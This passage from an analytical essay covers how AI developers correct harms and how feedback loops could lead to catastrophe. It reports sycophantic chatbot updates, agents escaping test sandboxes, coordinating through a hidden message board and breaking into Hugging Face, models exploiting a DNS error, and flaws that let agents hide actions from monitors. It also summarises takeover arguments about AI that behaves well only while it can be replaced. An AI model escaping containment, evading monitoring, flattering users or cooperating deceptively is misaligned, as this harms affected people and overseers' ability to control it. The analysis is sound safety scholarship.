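OpenAI's safety staff may also have wanted fewer dangerous conversations while its product staff wanted more people to come back. Competing aims like these can produce swings even without any delay. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10, the safety staff want 3 and the product staff want 7. If they take turns and each closes half of the remaining gap to their own target, warmth eventually alternates between about 4.3 and 5.7 indefinitely, though neither group overshoots its target. Agreeing on one target would stop these swings, but faster information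 would not.

The evidence fits competing aims somewhat better than overshoot. Altman presented the October change as one OpenAI could make because it had reduced a risk, not as the repair of a mistake. The known goal in the Code Orange memo was a number of users, not a level of warmth. OpenAI also made the friendlier manner optional, and later withdrew GPT-4o despite the protests. But Turley's complaint that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users suggests there was some overshoot too.

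To tell the two explanations apart, one would need every release's score on the same test of warmth and flattery, and the score OpenAI was aiming for each time. Scores that swung above and below a fixed target would indicate overshoot rather than a change in OpenAI's aims.

### Harm that few people complained about

Public complaints about HH led to a full rollback in about five days, because anyone could see the fault in a single answer.

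Harm in long private conversations took months to correct. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were one of the first signs of trouble, but they looked like praise. A person in a delusional spiral may be delighted with the chatbot, so complaints measure dissatisfaction better than they measure harm. OpenAI withdrew the HH update in April under public pressure, and the same kind of pressure led it to bring back GPT-4o in August.

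OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress or self-harm. Some staff had raised the risk of emotional dependence years earlier, when the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

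OpenAI released GPT-5 about five months after the March emails. By November 2025, the two reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life in April after discussing suicide with the chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

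A small A/B test would probably miss harm this rare, even if someone measured it. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these, since they also occur without chatbots. In a test with 10,000 people per version, about seven in each group would show such signs. If a new version doubled that to 14, chance could easily explain the difference. With a million people per version, the same doubling would be from 700 to 1,400, which would be unmistakable. But OpenAI describes its A/B tests in 2025 as tracking ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which would not reveal delusions.

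The October comparison also found that the correction was incomplete. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI has since reported improvements in detecting them.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been exchanging messages through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

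| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, and agents regained internet access and started a new message board |
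| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The problem was detected in late May, almost eight weeks before the alert that stopped the agents. The next step failed because the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. They fixed the outage and the security holes they knew of, then resumed the tests, but nobody checked whether the agents could still communicate. Once OpenAI understood its role, it informed the public within a day.

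OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause and stricter monitoring on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

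OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably exaggerates how well the monitoring would do in a new incident, because OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from this one.

In a new incident on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun on about the day of the incident. OpenAI responded far faster than it had in the summer, although the summer's repairs had not kept the model off the internet.

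During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company fixed the flaws before it restarted. It has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though 30 minutes are allowed for a human decision.

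#### The response at Anthropic

Anthropic had similar incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models entered real computer systems during tests because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which its testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

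Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, the company also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The public learned of the training pause only on 31 August, a month after the first disclosure.

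Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a badly configured task with no permitted solution, to see whether it stops or breaks the rules. This test checks for a known failure, and Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

#### A release on hold

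On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI delayed this release because of its researchers' concerns, whereas in April 2025 it had released HH despite its testers' doubts.

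A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November. Staff at both companies are discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced versions, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Holding back releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an internal research model drove it.

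### Pauses that outsiders can't check

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disclosed several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers it told had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

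Anthropic's latest delay, which moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, is even harder to verify. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if safety has not improved enough by January. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. Its writer still believes Anthropic moved the date, because the company had told prospective shareholders about a similar delay in October, and false statements in a share prospectus carry legal risk.

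The delay also lets Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work.

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained leading model for research on making future models more capable. If a new model arrived every six months, the wait would take up about 8 percent of each cycle. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Safety research may be hard to separate from capabilities research, since better monitoring of agents can also make them more useful.

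### Promises that developers can change

A commitment made in advance can shorten the time a company takes to decide on a correction. If it has promised to pause when a model reaches a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, its managers don't have to debate whether to pause when that happens. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contained such a promise until February 2026. The company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

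Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, especially if the others would not slow down in response. But a developer that pauses only when it is well ahead will not pause when competitors are close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

Nine months later, Anthropic postponed its pretraining anyway, without waiting for a rival to do the same. Dropping the promise therefore didn't rule out a costly pause, but it made one harder for outsiders to predict. Amodei now argues that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He wants the law to stop developers from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president,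 Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI systems could become.

### Laws that start after a model has gone

Legislation takes much longer than any of these corrections. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until August 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

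OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later, before the EU could use its enforcement powers, the RAISE Act took effect or the Illinois audits began. Lawsuits moved faster, and if the Raine family's case and others like it contributed to the removal, they did so within about six months. But OpenAI has not given them as a reason, and a lawsuit can begin only after someone has suffered harm.

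A law that passes slowly can still act quickly once it is in force. The same rule can apply to each new model, just as a speed limit applies to cars designed after it. The rule's effect depends more on which step it speeds up. A reporting deadline that began when a company recognised an incident would have changed little in July 2026, because OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after making the connection. Time was lost earlier, when a warning failed to reach the right people.

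Some of Amodei's proposals would address that earlier stage. Developers would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. In late May, such an evaluator might have noticed that an important warning had not been passed beyond one team, but only if they had seen the warning.

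### Whether correction can keep up

Some of this history supports the view that correction works once harm becomes visible. Ridicule led OpenAI to remove HH within days, and the psychiatrists found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI missed a warning for eight weeks in the summer, but in September it halted its most capable models on about the day of an incident. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks of AI very small by making the right choices. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what it is trying to build.

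Others expect correction to come too late because models change faster than the institutions that oversee them. Amodei shares much of this concern in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

The disagreement depends partly on how fast a problem grows while people are working out what to do. The following table applies an invented doubling time of four months to the delays described above:

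| Correction | Approximate delay | Growth of the problem in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of HH's release to full rollback | 5 days | 3% |
| First sighting of the agents' messages to the alert | 8 weeks | 37% |
| March 2025 emails to GPT-5 | 5 months | 2.4 times |
| Signing of the RAISE Act to its start | 12 months | 8 times |

If the problem doubled every four years, it would grow by only about 19 percent even over 12 months. Nobody has measured the real growth rate of either delusional spirals or escaping agents. Even a quick correction can't undo some harms, such as the deaths in 2025.

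OpenAI's much faster reaction in September is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the company's staff were already alert after the attack on Hugging Face. An unfamiliar problem after a quiet year would be a better test. Rather than wait for one, OpenAI could estimate its reaction time by having outsiders plant realistic warnings at unannounced times and recording how long each warning takes to reach someone who can stop a run.

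## Arguments that feedback loops could lead to catastrophe

Complaints, lawsuits and laws can correct an AI system only while people can make companies and governments respond. Some researchers argue that AI could gradually weaken this ability. They think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

Writers on existential risk from AI have mostly described a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Decisive scenarios can contain feedback loops, since a system that gains computing power may get better at gaining more of it. The loops in accumulative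 scenarios involve markets, governments and public debate, and no single system has to be powerful enough to take over.

### Targets that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives an early version of the argument. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure the result. Machine learning can apply trial and error to a huge number of strategies, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

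Institutions often pursue such goals as proxies, or stand-ins, for what they value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of caring about education but measuring test scores. Christiano expects proxies to diverge from real goals as AI gets better at optimizing the proxies. A police force that aims for fewer complaints could eventually achieve this by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

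A system that scores well gets more decisions to make, which gives it more ways to raise its score, including by influencing the people who check it. People can counter this feedback loop by noticing the problem and choosing a better measure. Christiano thinks this will work for a while, but that the checking will eventually become too complex for people, who will hand it to AI systems that are themselves trained to reach a measurable target.

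Williams and colleagues' simulated booking assistant is a small example of a failed fix. When a filter stopped it from lying about bookings, it learned to talk people out of travelling. But OpenAI withdrew the flattering HH version of ChatGPT, even though it had done well in A/B tests, because anyone could see the fault. Christiano's argument therefore depends on faults that people can't see. In the discussion below his essay, he imagines AI systems that learn to produce results people find acceptable on video. He thinks the videos would still look fine after people had lost control.

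He doesn't identify a moment when this becomes irreversible, and writes that there may never be a "discrete point" when most people agree that things have gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of the essay does describe a threshold, beyond which society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and they would do well in training because good performance earns them more responsibility. They would behave well as long as people could replace them. Past the threshold, they would have less reason to cooperate, and a war or cyberattack might set off such a failure. Christiano adds that by preventing small failures, people could miss the warning that a medium-sized one would give.

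In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that he expected people to avoid catastrophe in the median case, and that the stage described in the first half of his essay might last only about a year. Carl Shulman, another researcher, then argued that such intermediate stages are unstable. People with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and undo harms such as manipulating users for clicks. If they could no longer do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On either view, people would have only a short time to interrupt the loop.

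### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and competition will push institutions to use it.
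3. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less.
4. A loss of influence in one area will make it easier to lose influence in the others.
5. People will eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Companies pay wages, workers spend them, and companies produce what workers want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and that labour has received about 60 percent of output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. The expectation of automation could also strengthen the loop, because if people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, employers will find fewer skilled workers and have more reason to automate.

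Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an unjust order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. AI surveillance and weapons could also make a revolt much harder.

The cultural part of the argument is that AI systems could remove a natural limit on harmful ideologies. A movement that destroys its followers has had nobody left to spread it, but AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep spreading its ideology without them. As an early example of a cultural loop, the paper describes "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data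 of later models, some of which easily imitate Sydney when prompted. But a model that can imitate a character hasn't necessarily acquired its behaviour, and developers now usually train their products to avoid such behaviour, a balancing loop that has worked so far.

#### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on governments to restrain companies, or on public opinion to restrain governments, because influence can also flow in harmful directions. For example, a company that replaces its workers with AI becomes richer, spends some of the money on lobbying and advertising, and gets rules and public attitudes that let it automate further.

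A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would rely on the government for that income, and it would no longer need their taxes.

Such loops could lead to catastrophe without running away, but only if the links between areas of society are strong, and nobody has measured those links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of influence people lose in the economy, culture or government makes them lose another 0.3 points in each of the other two. The loop gain is then 0.6, and if AI directly removes 10 points of influence in all three areas, the total loss settles at 25 points in each. With 0.45 instead of 0.3, the gain is 0.9 and the loss reaches 100 points. People would then lose all their influence, even though the gain is still below 1, the level at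 which the loop would run away.

Kulveit and colleagues call the final loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", but they say researchers still need to find out where any tipping points lie. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but no longer steer society, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Only absolute disempowerment directly threatens survival, so the claim that relative disempowerment would lead to it needs separate evidence.

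### A weakened society and a trigger

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and household devices give criminals a way into power and communication networks. In one feedback loop, governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

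In the scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Engineers, courts and governments might have dealt with each of these problems in calmer times, but they fail because earlier disruptions have weakened them.

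A simple calculation shows how gradual damage could create a point of no return. Let R be society's resilience on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that AI causes a fixed amount of damage each year and that people repair 0.2·R·(1 − R/100) points. Repair is slow when little is broken, but also when R is low, because a badly damaged society has few means to rebuild. These are invented rules, and they give the following results:

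| Damage per year | Level where resilience settles | Point of no return | Time to repair half of a small extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 95 | 5 | 4 years |
| 3 points | 82 | 18 | 5.5 years |
| 4.5 points | 66 | 34 | 11 years |
| 4.9 points | 57 | 43 | 25 years |

With damage of 1 point a year, only a shock of about 90 points would cause a collapse. At 4.9 points a year, a shock of 15 points is enough, even though resilience had seemed stable. Above 5 points a year, repair can't keep up and society collapses without any shock. Recovery from small losses slows well before the collapse, which could serve as a warning.

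The irreversibility comes from the assumption that a society with no resilience can't repair anything. If rebuilding could start from almost nothing, the point of no return might disappear. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the world couldn't recover from one, since most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted did recover.

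### Whether people keep ownership, votes and choices

People who lose their wages could still live on shares, rents or public payments, and could use AI advisers to manage their money. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise treats whether AI systems would gain power and whether people would then lose it as separate questions.

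Kulveit and colleagues answer with an argument by Millidge (2025), who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth. If people's property grows by 5 percent a year and AI-controlled wealth grows by 15 percent, people's share of the total falls from 90 percent to about half in 24 years, even though they become more than three times as rich.

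This example works only if people don't own the faster-growing businesses or can't tell them what to do. The entrepreneurs who overtook the aristocracy were people too. If a few shareholders controlled the AI companies, most people might lose influence, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that humanity would lose control depends on owners holding legal title but no longer understanding or directing their companies' decisions.

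People can vote whether or not they are economically useful. Pensioners produce little of what they consume, yet politicians listen closely to them. This weakens the first premise, although workers may support pensions because they expect to retire themselves. Norway also complicates the comparison with rentier states, since it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes, so it is an easier test than a country where hardly anyone worked.

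Consumers can also leave a product they dislike. Complaints from paying customers persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o within days. However, switching from one chatbot to another doesn't reduce people's overall dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that refusing to use AI will put people at a disadvantage once most work and social life are conducted through it, much as going without a lawyer does now in the legal system.

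### Resistance and regulation

People have fought earlier technologies that threatened their livelihoods. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and labour strikes such as the one by American screenwriters in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

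Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team consider only reinforcing loops and treat the public as passive. He is right that they say little about organised resistance, but his criticism goes too far. The central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper by Kulveit's team, is that strikes, votes and revolts will lose their force, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way.

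The historical cases support both sides. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect, so it shows that people resist but not that their resistance succeeds. Tobacco companies used their money to influence laws and public attitudes for decades, but many governments eventually corrected this by taxing and restricting smoking. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that tobacco never made voters, officials or workers unnecessary. Strikes are powerful because employers need the strikers, so they would achieve much less if AI could do the strikers' jobs the next day.

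Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social break that people cause because they expect transformative AI. This break could happen before such AI exists. In that case, a balancing loop would slow the spread of AI but might destabilise society.

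#### Countries that choose differently

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. A region that kept people in charge could show others an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put such a region at a disadvantage.

Whether a country would keep people in charge depends on how much growth it would give up by doing so. If keeping people in charge reduced annual growth from 3 percent to 2 percent, the economy would be about a quarter smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, which many voters might accept. But if the country grew by 3 percent a year while a rival with an equally large economy grew by 13 percent, its economy would be about 6 percent of the rival's size after 30 years, which could leave it unable to defend itself. The argument from competition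 is therefore much stronger if AI causes extremely fast growth.

### Ceilings, and harm without loss of control

The loops might also level off. Some customers may always prefer human teachers, nurses or musicians, and laws may reserve certain decisions for people. The argument fails if these roles leave people enough influence to correct the rest of the system. But leveling off would help little if people had already lost 90 percent of their influence by then.

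Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on work by Korinek and Suh (2024), in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because workers become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages early on therefore wouldn't rule out a later collapse.

Another objection is that widespread harm can occur without a loss of control. If a chatbot made 10 million people lonelier, a parliament could still restrict it. The harm would support the argument for catastrophe only if it reduced people's ability to respond, for instance by leaving voters unable to agree on basic facts. The experiments on flattery, attachment and political opinion did not test for a reduced ability to respond.

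Davidson considers a version of gradual disempowerment in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. He compares it with the first half of Christiano's essay and thinks it is worth considering, but he isn't convinced it is plausible. Kulveit and colleagues think the problem could arise even if each system followed its instructions. Their reason, which Kulveit summarises in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), is that institutions have served people mostly because people were useful to them. An AI system that faithfully served a ministry might protect the ministry's budget and powers at citizens' expense. Ministers could change its instructions, unless they relied on the same system to tell them what was wrong. Much of the disagreement is about whether leaders would notice the problem in time and want to act.

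### Years of change and weeks of evidence

The arguments describe changes over years or decades. Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040 but gives no real timescale. Critch (2024), whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 40 percent probability that people will gradually cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal estimate and does not come from a model.

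By comparison, the median participant finished Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle in 5.4 minutes, the trials of chatbot companionship lasted four weeks, and the experiment on X lasted seven weeks. A process that took 15 years would last more than 100 times as long as the X experiment. Longer trials of the same kind still wouldn't test the premises, because they follow individual users and the premises concern companies and governments.

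Existing models don't establish whether these feedback loops could lead to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain in which AI displaces workers, who can then no longer afford basic needs. The chain doesn't return to its starting point, so it isn't a feedback loop. The wage model in *Gradual Disempowerment* takes the pace of automation as given, so it leaves out any feedback on that pace. A 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama does contain a loop of self-improving AI, but according to Jedlička it assumes that limited resources are the only constraint. Kasirzadeh writes that researchers still need to build dynamic models of the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that smaller AI-caused disruptions could add up to an existential catastrophe, and check them against historical data and controlled experiments.

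Researchers could nevertheless test many of the premises before any catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of output that comes from AI, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Such figures would show how much people had handed over, but not whether institutions had become less responsive. The following observations would be more informative:

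| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments that get more of their revenue from AI companies become less responsive to voters than similar governments | Responsiveness stays the same as the source of revenue changes |
| AI makes people less necessary | Labour's share of income falls for years as AI use grows | The share holds steady even after AI has taken over many tasks |
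| Losses spread from one area to another | Regions that automate early go on to weaken their rules on AI | Voters in those regions tighten the rules |
| Better measures eventually stop working | Scores improve while independent checks find worse results | Independent checks improve too, including on problems nobody had targeted |
| Accumulated disruption weakens resilience | Recovery from similar power cuts or cyberattacks takes longer as AI spreads | Recovery stays as fast or gets faster |
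| People can't reverse the process | Organisations that try to work without AI find it harder every year | They can switch it off for a month and keep essential services running |

The first and third comparisons could begin with towns and regions that gain a large data centre, where local tax revenue would then depend less on residents' wages. Researchers could compare public services and council decisions there with those in similar places that narrowly missed out on the same project. A few years of data could show whether the first links exist and how strong they are, though not how a country without workers would behave.
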